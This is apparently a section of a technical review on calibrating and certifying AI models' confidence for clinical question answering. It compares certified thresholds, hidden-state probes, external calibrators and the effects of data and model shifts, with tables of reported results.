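| Threshold | Combinations with any accepted answers | Combinations with over 20% errors on the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8, no labels | 28 | 12 |
| Lowest with an observed error of at most 20% | 36 | 14 |
| Certified by Learn-then-Test | 20 | 1 |

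The fixed threshold of 0.8 would have been safe if the scores were calibrated, but in the worst case 72.3% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The one certified threshold that failed had an error rate of 20.9%, and an occasional failure is expected with $\delta = 0.05$. The rows cover different combinations, because the fixed threshold was tested only with BICR and InternalInspector, while the other two rows also include mean token entropy and P(True). Certification succeeded in only 20 of 60 combinations, so part of its safety came from accepting no answers in the harder ones. In a repeat of the comparison with smaller samples of labels, the uncorrected threshold exceeded 20% error in 409 of 778 cases and the certified one in 1 of 210.

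Neither AUROC nor ECE predicted how many answers an estimator could certify. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and mean token entropy had almost the same AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, but with one threshold for all five models' pooled answers, BICR certified 2.1% of them and entropy 7.1%. On SLAKE, InternalInspector had the lowest ECE, 0.031, but certified fewer answers than either score based on word probabilities. Certification depends on the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, while AUROC and ECE average over all answers.

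### Retraining or certifying

A clinic can use all its labels to certify a threshold for an existing probe, or use some of them to train a new probe on local cases, which leaves fewer for certification. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the first option with an even split between training and certification. They did not retrain the models that answered the questions. The figures are certified coverage at an error limit of 20%, averaged over five random draws of the labels.

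| Probe and primary model | Dataset | Labelled questions | All labels for the threshold | Half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR, five models pooled | SLAKE | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| InternalInspector, five models pooled | SLAKE | 1,000 | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| BICR, five models pooled | GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| BICR, five models pooled | PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |
| BICR, Qwen3-VL-8B | SLAKE | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |
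| BICR, Qwen3-VL-8B | SLAKE | 1,000 | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| InternalInspector, Gemma-3-27B | SLAKE | 1,000 | 49.6% | 35.8% |

Retraining raised the pooled coverage on SLAKE from 6.8% to 37.6%, but a clinic that uses one model should expect a smaller gain. A pooled threshold has to work for models whose accuracy differs widely. When the researchers certified each model separately, BICR's coverage averaged about 25% before retraining and 40% after it. Much of the pooled gain therefore probably came from putting the five models' scores on a common scale. Platt scaling for each model, which does only that, raised the pooled coverage to 15.0%.

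With 500 labels, retraining cut the coverage for Qwen3-VL-8B from 48.7% to 5.1%. The smaller number of labels left for certification explains only part of the drop, because coverage with the original probe still averaged 29.5% when 250 labels were used for certification. The rest must come from the new probe, which was trained on only 250 questions. With 1,000 labels, retraining was the better choice for this model. When labels are scarce and the existing score works well, a clinic should use them to set the threshold.

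A clinic can't use BICR or InternalInspector if its vendor keeps the network private, but it can certify any score it can compute. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the question's text and benchmark metadata, without the image, the answer or any internal states. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR and 0.835 for the retrained one. It certified 13.3% of the pooled answers, about twice as many as the original BICR but far fewer than the retrained one. It certified no answers on the other two datasets.

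The retrained probes did not detect when a model ignored the image. On GMAI-MMBench, the researchers replaced each image with unrelated photographs and found the answers that stayed the same. Those answers were slightly less accurate than the rest, but only P(True) gave them significantly lower confidence, while the original and retrained probes did not.

### Stricter limits and more serious errors

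A 20% error rate is too high for most clinical uses, but stricter limits left few or no answers to accept. At a 10% limit, none of the pooled tests in the main comparison produced a certificate. Single models did better, mostly on SLAKE, where the highest coverage was 26.9%, for InternVL3.5-14B with a retrained BICR. At 5%, none of the 462 tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues produced a certificate.

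The models' accuracy doesn't explain the result at 5%, because with a perfect ranking a clinic could have accepted about 64% of the SLAKE answers and 42% of the PATH-VQA answers at that error rate. A shortage of labels may explain some of it on SLAKE, where the calibration half had 1,047 questions. But GMAI-MMBench had 10,878, so the main problem there was that too many of the highest-scoring answers were wrong.

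The accepted answers also tended to be for questions with less potential for harm. The researchers sorted SLAKE's questions into three levels of potential harm, which a language model had drafted and no clinician had checked. The most serious level made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those that BICR could accept at a 20% error rate. A single limit on the error rate counts a wrong answer about the type of scan the same as a missed abnormality. When errors on the most serious questions counted nine times as much as errors on the least serious ones, the achievable coverage fell from 34.6% to 19.9%.

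### Counting correlated answers

The binomial calculation assumes that labelled answers are independent. In the pooled tests, five models answered every question, and several often got the same hard question wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore counted each question once, using the error rate among its accepted answers. On SLAKE, BICR certified 6.0% of answers this way. Treating the five answers to each question as independent raised the figure to 26.9%, but the guarantee failed because the average error per question on the test half was 20.9%, above the 20% limit.

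Questions are not fully independent either, because SLAKE has about 12 per image. The 6.0% applies to new questions about the same 180 images. Covering questions about new images requires treating each image as the independent unit, and none of the original estimators then certified anything on SLAKE. The retrained BICR still certified 30.6% with 1,000 labelled questions.

A clinic needs an error guarantee for new patients, so it should count patients when it calculates the bound. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that dismisses mammograms without a radiologist's review. Each examination includes several images, so *TRUST* assigns the examination the highest cancer score among its images and counts it once in the Clopper–Pearson bound.

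## Whether access to model internals adds anything

The probes that certified the most answers used hidden states, which most vendors keep private. What a clinic loses without them depends on whether it needs calibration or discrimination.

Calibration on a fixed population doesn't require access to model internals, because recalibration can replace any external score $S$ with $E[z \mid S]$, the fraction of answers with that score that were correct.

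Discrimination can improve with more information. Let $H$ be an internal signal, such as a hidden state. The lowest Brier scores that a calibrator could reach without and with $H$ satisfy

$$E\bigl[(z - E[z \mid S])^2\bigr] \;\ge\; E\bigl[(z - E[z \mid S, H])^2\bigr].$$

The difference between the two sides is $E\bigl[(E[z \mid S,H] - E[z \mid S])^2\bigr]$, the average squared change in the estimate when the internal signal is added. It is zero only if the signal never changes the estimate.

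Calibrator B from the earlier example gave 700 answers a score of 0.95, and 665 of them were right. Suppose an internal signal splits these answers into a group of 600, with 594 right, and a group of 100, with 71 right. The first group's score becomes 0.99 and the second group's becomes 0.71. The other 300 answers keep their score of 0.45.

| | External score only | With the internal signal |
|---|---|---|
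| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Coverage at 5% error | 70% | 70% |
| Coverage at 1% error | 0% | 60% |

Both scores are calibrated. A clinic with a 5% error limit would accept the same 700 answers with or without the split. With a 1% limit, it could accept none before the split and 600 after it, six of them wrong.

The inequality applies to the best possible calibrators. A calibrator trained on a limited number of labels can overfit to the hidden state and perform worse than one that uses only external signals.

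There is also reason to expect a small gain. Once a language model's weights are fixed, the text it has processed determines its hidden states. If an outsider had all of that text, $H$ would add no information, and a calibrator with unlimited data could do as well without it. Hidden states would then help only by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from. They add new information when the model processes text that the outsider never sees, such as a vendor's hidden instructions or unpublished reasoning. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much hidden states help in practice.

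### Models predicting their own correctness

If a model had private evidence about its own errors, it should learn to predict them better than another model trained on the same record. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which have the same layer count and hidden size. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness and the other model's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the AUROCs.

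| Predictor | Llama, question only | Qwen, question only | Llama, with response | Qwen, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama would with 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves, because Llama gets 78.3% of the exam right and always guessing "right" would do about as well. The AUROCs are more informative, but they also show no clear advantage for self-prediction. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC for self-prediction from the question was about 0.01 higher, which is roughly the standard error of a single AUROC on a test of 3,500 questions.

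When the predictors could also see the response, Qwen was better at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam right. Qwen also judged Llama's answers better than its own, probably because a model that gives a wrong answer tends to rate it as correct.

They found a similar pattern without any training. Among five smaller models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, the lowest being for its own answers. Only Mistral-7B was better at judging its own answers than those of the other models, but the other four were all better at judging Mistral's answers than Mistral was.

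This tests hidden states indirectly because a fine-tuned model processes the question again. It has the same weights as the model that answered, but not the activations from the original answer.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how much each part of the visible text contributes by removing parts of the input from two calibrators. They compared one trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's answers with a general one trained on the answers of eight models. The figures are AUROCs for predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

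| Input to the calibrator | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question, chosen option and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the first calibrator's improvement over chance and almost three quarters of the second's. The chosen option lets the calibrator use its own knowledge of the subject, and the full response adds the wording and any reasoning. An outsider can see all three inputs. The ablation doesn't show how much of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC comes from information only the model has, because lucky guesses and grading errors also contribute to that gap.

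A calibrator trained on a larger record of errors predicted correctness better than models judging their own answers. The general calibrator, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for the same model trained only on its own answers. For Llama3-70B, the general calibrator reached 0.849, while Llama's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right reached 0.584. At a 5% error limit, the general calibrator gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own probabilities.

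### Private information on questions where models disagree

A model may have private information about its own correctness even when self-prediction is no more accurate than prediction from outside. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that language models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A signal that predicts whether one model will be right therefore predicts the other's success most of the time, even if it contains nothing specific to the other.

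Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had answered. One version used the hidden states of the model whose correctness it had to predict, and the others used those of a different model that had processed the same question. The different model's hidden states count as external signals for a clinic, because anyone can run an open model on a question.

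On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over another model's for predicting its reliability. On factual questions, only Gemma gained from using its own hidden states. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the better outside predictor for each of the other two models, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. On mathematics, other models' hidden states worked as well as the model's own for all three models.

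Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same predictors only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, predictors using a model's own hidden states now outperformed those using the best hidden states from other models in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics there was still no advantage. The results held when they replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network.

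The paper describes the factual gain as about 5%, meaning that the model's own hidden states closed about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. When the test added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside predictor, the gain for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. Using each model's best layer instead of the average over layers raised this gain to between 0.030 and 0.081.

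The private signal is weak even on the factual questions where models disagreed. The layer-averaged gains and percentages imply that a model's own hidden states reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on those questions. On the full factual test sets, the best hidden states from other models reached roughly 0.73 to 0.81.

Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the outside predictor at a disadvantage. It has partly learned to predict whether the other model will be right, and on these questions the target is always wrong when the other model is right. Ashuach and colleagues address a related objection, that these questions are simply harder, by replying that difficulty should weaken both predictors equally, whereas the outside predictor's performance fell more. That supports their claim that model-specific information exists. But a clinic has to score every answer, including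 the 80% on which the models agree, so the full test sets are a better guide to how useful that information is.

Two further results fit the idea that the private part of the signal concerns memory. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as it would if the model gradually retrieved a fact or failed to. On mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth, perhaps because a problem's difficulty lies mostly in its structure, which any model can represent. Even on factual questions, much of the signal is public. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the model's own hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their improvement over chance.

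Many medical questions combine recall with reasoning, and the study tested none of that kind. It also didn't give the outside predictors the model's answer, which a clinic would have and which improved prediction considerably in Xiao and colleagues' ablation.

### The case for hidden-state predictors

Several studies report that hidden states predict correctness well. Most of these studies compared hidden states with a weak external method, so they are limited evidence that someone without access to them would predict correctness less well.

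*LLM Microscope* predicted whether answers were right with about 75% accuracy from the activations at the first word of the answer. Its external baselines were two prompts that asked the model for its confidence, with no training on past errors. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, a classifier that used word probabilities decoded from each layer had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.582 for the better prompt. For the newer Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.790 and 0.783, so an untrained prompt was almost as good. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used an even weaker baseline, the length of the prompt.

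*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 16 methods for detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the best method that used hidden states had an AUROC of 0.820, and the best that used only text had 0.737. The gap was larger when the model had to call software tools (0.932 against 0.788).

However, the two leading hidden-state methods learned from labelled errors, and the text-only methods (stated confidence and three measures of agreement among samples) did not. Access to internals alone gave no advantage, since methods that used internals had an average AUROC of 0.700 on the same question-answering tasks, compared with 0.702 for text-only methods. Labels may not explain the whole lead, because a hidden-state method designed to train without them scored 0.775 on these tasks, which also beat every text-only method.

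*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* makes a stronger case for its calibrator's efficiency than for its accuracy. The calibrator is a small network that takes hidden states from the primary model's last layer. The researchers trained it on attempts at mathematics problems that the primary model made during its own training, so it learned from many errors that the finished model no longer makes. Across five mathematics tests, its AUROC was 0.896 and its ECE was 0.096.

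Agreement among ten samples had a comparable AUROC, and on one set of 500 problems it reached 0.945. Its ECE was higher overall, but a clinic could correct that by recalibrating on labelled answers. The sampling time is harder to reduce. Each extra sample takes about 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.2 milliseconds per response for the small network.

The studies that did train a competing predictor on external signals found that access to internals gave a smaller advantage or none. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted its eventual correctness on logic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

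That gap shrank against stronger baselines. On 1,164 further puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did as well as the hidden states. The probe still detected more than question difficulty, because it ranked the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. But a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was also in the visible text. Once several samples were complete, adding the probe did not measurably improve on predictions from their agreement.

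The comparison between hidden states and QueRE's follow-up questions was mixed, with each ahead on some tests.

### What hidden states add to a strong external baseline

The inequality at the start of this section concerns what $H$ adds to $S$, so the fairest test is to build the best external predictor first and then add hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One was a multiple-choice test. In the other, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist.

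Their external predictor combined five groups of signals: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a group that included token probabilities and agreement among samples. They fitted a logistic regression to each group and another to combine the results. They then added the score from a logistic regression on the hidden state to the combination. All figures are AUROCs.

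| Model and task | External signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the identifier task, hidden states did very well alone but added almost nothing to the external signals, which left little room for improvement. The identifier by itself gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. On the multiple-choice test, hidden states alone did slightly better than all the external signals together, and adding them to those signals clearly improved performance.

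The gain from hidden states also depended on how much of Llama's response the external predictor received. When it received only the text of the chosen option, hidden states appeared to add 0.060. Including the full response, in which Llama explains its choice, cut this to 0.039.

These figures could be too high or too low for a real clinic. The external predictor represented text by counting words and short runs of characters, so it couldn't use knowledge of cybersecurity to judge an answer. A fine-tuned language model like Xiao and colleagues' could, so hidden states might add less to it. But the external predictor also used token probabilities, which many vendors withhold. When Li and colleagues removed both these probabilities and the sampling signals, hidden states added more, although the combined predictor became less accurate. A clinic that has only the text might therefore lose more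 by lacking hidden states than the table suggests.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small difference. Hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor based on the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that hidden states should be more useful for predicting whether a model will refuse or invent an answer, because that depends on the model itself. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent.

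That distinction matters for research on whether models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour, where results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts, and neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did. Even a clear advantage in such tests wouldn't show that a model knows when it is wrong.

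Someone without access to a model's internals can also build a substitute for them. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trained a smaller open model to imitate the primary model's outputs, and estimated reliability from the imitation. For Llama 2 70B, its average AUROC was 6.7% higher than that of the best method that used the primary model's internals. The comparison covered only a representative selection of internal methods, so a probe trained on labelled errors might have done better.

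### What an outsider cannot establish without new labels

Someone with access to a model's weights can check that the file hasn't changed since the calibrator was trained. A clinic that uses the model through an API can only compare outputs, so it can't be sure the model is still the same. QueRE's follow-up questions can often reveal that a vendor has replaced one model with another, but they may miss a small update. A calibrator that takes the model's name as an input would go on using the old model's record if the vendor kept the name.

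Detecting a change also doesn't show whether the answers have become less accurate. Suppose that after an update, calibrator B still gives 700 of every 1,000 answers a score of 0.95, but only 630 of them are right, down from 665. The error rate among accepted answers has doubled from 5% to 10% with no change in the scores. Access to the weights would confirm the update, but measuring the new error rate would still require correctness labels.

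The clinic needs to label a fair number of answers to detect a rise in the error rate. If it labels 100 newly accepted answers and raises an alarm at ten or more errors, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm when the error rate is still 5%, but only a 55% chance of catching a rise to 10%. With 300 labels and an alarm at 23 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about the same, and the clinic would catch the rise about nine times in ten.

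## What happens when the data or the model changes

A model update is one of four changes that can make a calibrator's scores wrong. Let $x$ be a case, $y$ its true answer and $a$ the primary model's answer, which is right when $a = y$.

| Change | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases (covariate shift) | $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A hospital buys a second scanner |
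| Prevalence (label shift) | $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | An epidemic ends |
| What counts as correct (concept shift) | $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | A guideline lowers the threshold for a diagnosis |
| Primary model | $a$ for a given $x$ | $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ | A vendor updates the software |

Real changes often combine several of these. A clinic that starts screening people without symptoms will see fewer sick patients, and the sick ones will tend to have milder disease. Any of the four also invalidates the guarantee on a certified threshold.

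A change in the mix of cases makes a calibrator's scores wrong when the calibrator lacks an input that affects accuracy. Calibrator B from the earlier example gave 700 answers a score of 0.95. Of these, 500 were about scans from one machine, and 490 of them were right. The other 200 were about scans from a second machine, and 175 of them were right. If the hospital moves patients so that 200 scans come from the first machine and 500 from the second, only about 634 of the 700 answers will be right. Answers scored 0.95 will then be right 90.5% of the time, and the error rate among accepted answers will have nearly doubled, although the model is as accurate on each machine as before. A calibrator that took the machine as an input would have scored the two groups 0.98 and 0.875, and both scores would still be correct after the change.

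A change in what counts as correct can affect a calibrator's performance even when the inputs stay the same. ClinTrust, the calibrator for summaries of hospital records, produced rankings that agreed less with physicians' labels than with a language model's, although only the standard of correctness differed.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

A diagnostic model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity detects 90% of patients who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. If 30% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model correctly reports it in 270 of the 300 sick patients and wrongly reports it in 70 of the 700 healthy ones. If 5% have the disease, the model correctly reports it in 45 of the 50 sick patients and wrongly reports it in 95 of the 950 healthy ones.

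| | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results that are positive | 34% | 14% |
| Positive results that are right | 79% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 95% | 99% |
| All results that are right | 90% | 90% |

A calibrator fitted at 30% prevalence would still give positive results a score of 0.79 in the other setting, where only 32% of them are correct. An audit of overall accuracy would miss this error, because the model is right on 90% of patients in both settings.

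Discrimination improves when prevalence falls. With scores of 0.79 for positive results and 0.95 for negative ones, the calibrator has an AUROC of 0.70 at 30% prevalence and 0.95 at 5%. At the lower prevalence, 95% of the errors are positive results and 95% of the right answers are negative ones, so the two scores separate errors from right answers well. An evaluation that reported only AUROC would therefore show an improvement even though the score for positive results had become badly misleading. A calibrator needs to be tested at the prevalences it will meet, as Fang and colleagues did when they tested their brain-scan monitor at three.

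If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a clinic that knows the new prevalence can correct the scores without any new labels. Let $\pi$ be the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease after any given result by

$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When prevalence falls from 30% to 5%, $k = 0.123$. A positive result that was right 79% of the time had odds of 3.86 of being right. Multiplying by 0.123 gives 0.47, so it is now right 32% of the time. A negative result is right when the patient is healthy, so its odds of being right are divided by $k$ instead.

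The two kinds of result therefore need opposite corrections. Suppose the calibrator gave both a positive and a negative result a score of 0.9. After the change in prevalence, the positive result should score 0.525 and the negative one 0.987. A single recalibration map can't produce both scores from the same input, so the clinic should fit one map to positive results and another to negative ones.

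The assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same is weakest when the clinic gets a different kind of patient. If the new patients have milder disease, the model may miss more of them, and the formula won't account for the additional missed cases.

### When the ranking survives

A few hundred labels or fewer are often enough to repair a calibrator that still ranks answers well after the data or model changes. Xiao and colleagues trained a general calibrator on eight models' answers to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, then applied it to free-form answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. It ranked those answers as well as a calibrator trained on TriviaQA did, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. Its probabilities were much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA answers cut the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

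The same calibrator worked without adjustment when the questions stayed the same and only the primary model was new. On MMLU answers from Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.876 and an ECE of 0.017. A calibrator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers did slightly worse, at 0.853 and 0.026. For the larger Qwen3-32B, also absent from the training data, the calibrator did about as well as one trained on that model's own answers.

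Pinocchio's probabilities held up less well when the primary model changed. Hayes and colleagues tested it on thirteen models that were not used in its training. These came from eight organisations and included GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the calibrator was finished. The mean AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.862 for the models used in training. They then recalibrated its scores for four of the thirteen, all open models, and averaged the results over 25 random samples of 100 labelled answers.

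| Primary model | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| All four | 0.810 | 0.259 | 0.076 | 0.058 |

An average gap of 26 percentage points makes the original scores useless as probabilities. The result probably differs from Xiao and colleagues' because the new models were less like those used in training. Xiao and colleagues trained their calibrator on models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, a range that includes Qwen3-32B, and tested it on new models using a familiar exam. Most of Pinocchio's training answers came from the strongest models available, and the four open models are much weaker.

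The models used to train the calibrator also affect how well its ranking transfers. When Hayes and colleagues trained it only on the four strongest models, its mean AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Each addition also enlarged the training set, so the variety of models may not explain the whole gain. A clinic that expects to change vendors should still prefer a calibrator trained on models of varied ability.

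Pinocchio's ranking worsened less when the questions were new. In each of four further experiments, Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks out of the training data. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. The researchers advise users to check the ranking on a labelled sample from the intended setting, then recalibrate if the ranking is still good and fine-tune the calibrator if it is not.

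A change of equipment can also harm a model's calibration more than its ranking. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, trained a classifier on images from dermatoscopes (skin magnifiers) and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its ranking held up comparatively well, but its calibration worsened and it could handle a smaller share of cases without deferral. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each of the four diagnoses equally, fell from 74% to 55%.

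### When recalibration repairs only the probabilities

An endoscopy study separates the two kinds of damage. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect abnormalities such as polyps in 6,746 images of the digestive tract. They first split the images at random, then trained new networks only on the images with the most common pixel dimensions and tested them on the rest.

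| | Random split | Different resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting abnormality | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Sensitivity | 94.5% | 41.7% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 87.4% |
| ECE before recalibration | 0.015 | 0.172 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | not reported | 0.036 |

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one fitted constant, here about 3, which turns a probability of 0.95 into roughly 0.73. The resulting probabilities were nearly right on average. But the scaling keeps every score on the same side of 0.5, so the networks still missed 58% of the abnormalities at that threshold. The AUROC also stayed at 0.723. Isotonic regression reached an even lower ECE, 0.017, but didn't improve the ranking either.

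The recalibration also took more labels than in the language-model examples. The researchers repeated it with 20 random samples, each containing about 1,770 labelled images from the new resolutions.

Deferring all but the quarter of images on which the networks were most confident, judged by their own uncertainty, raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. The gain came mainly from recognising normal images. The accepted cases were still not safe, because the networks missed 39% of the abnormalities among them.

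Resolution may not be the main cause of the drop. Only 837 images had the most common dimensions, so the second set of networks had less than a sixth of the data available to the first. Resolution may also correlate with the body part or the make of endoscope. The experiment used the networks' own probabilities, not an external calibrator, but the same limit on recalibration applies to any score.

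### When the ranking is lost

In language models, a change in the difficulty of the questions can leave confidence no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to consult medical documents only when it was unsure, which requires it to be less confident on the questions it would get wrong. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three tests and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most probable options.

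| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The documents helped most on the specialist questions, where confidence did not predict which answers were wrong. Four other signals did no better on a sample of 200 of these questions. The AUROC was 0.522 for agreement among five sampled answers and between 0.39 and 0.40 for stated confidence, the highest option probability and the entropy of the options.

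She and her colleagues then tried to correct the confidence scores by reversing them, reshaping their ranks and weighting them by how much each question resembled the licensing exam. The best AUROC on the specialist questions was 0.507. Reshaping can't improve AUROC because any increasing map preserves the order of the scores. A classifier could tell specialist questions from exam questions, but the weighting failed because knowing that a question is unfamiliar isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

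Lucky guesses explain part of the result. The specialist questions have ten options, so a model that could reliably answer 5% of them and guessed the rest at random would score about 15%. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no confidence signal can distinguish from wrong ones. Even a signal that perfectly identified the guesses could not achieve an AUROC above about 0.68. The estimate of 0.506 is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.04, because it rests on only 74 right answers.

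The stated confidence of more accurate models was somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not consistently. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of a sample of the specialist questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.614, down from 0.869 on the licensing exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.408. However, its AUROC was only 0.542 on the licensing exam, so the harder questions can't fully explain its poor result.

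The study tested only raw confidence signals, not trained calibrators, so a calibrator that uses the answer's text and some specialist medical knowledge might still rank the answers by reliability. The results do show that a clinic cannot validate a model's confidence on exam questions and then rely on it for the hardest cases.

### What a trained confidence score learns

Training on past errors could fail in the same way if it teaches a calibrator only about familiar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They fine-tuned each of ten open models, together with a linear probe on its hidden states, to predict its own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They then tested the models on topics absent from the training set.

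They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whether or not the favoured option is right. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

Accuracy and consistency can differ widely. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

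The trained predictors' confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. But whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. On new arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model was confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option.

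The switch was clearest in models trained on arithmetic, whose confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the distance from the nearest training questions grew.

Yax and colleagues compare the knowledge of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching a model answer questions. An external calibrator is such an observer, so its knowledge should also be specific to the subjects it was learned on. Learning that a model is weak at kidney disease gives a calibrator little information about the model's performance in ophthalmology.

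The fallback on consistency carries over less well to external calibrators because it came from the model's own hidden states, which they can't access. A calibrator gets a similar signal only if someone samples several answers, and that signal also misses errors that repeat every time.

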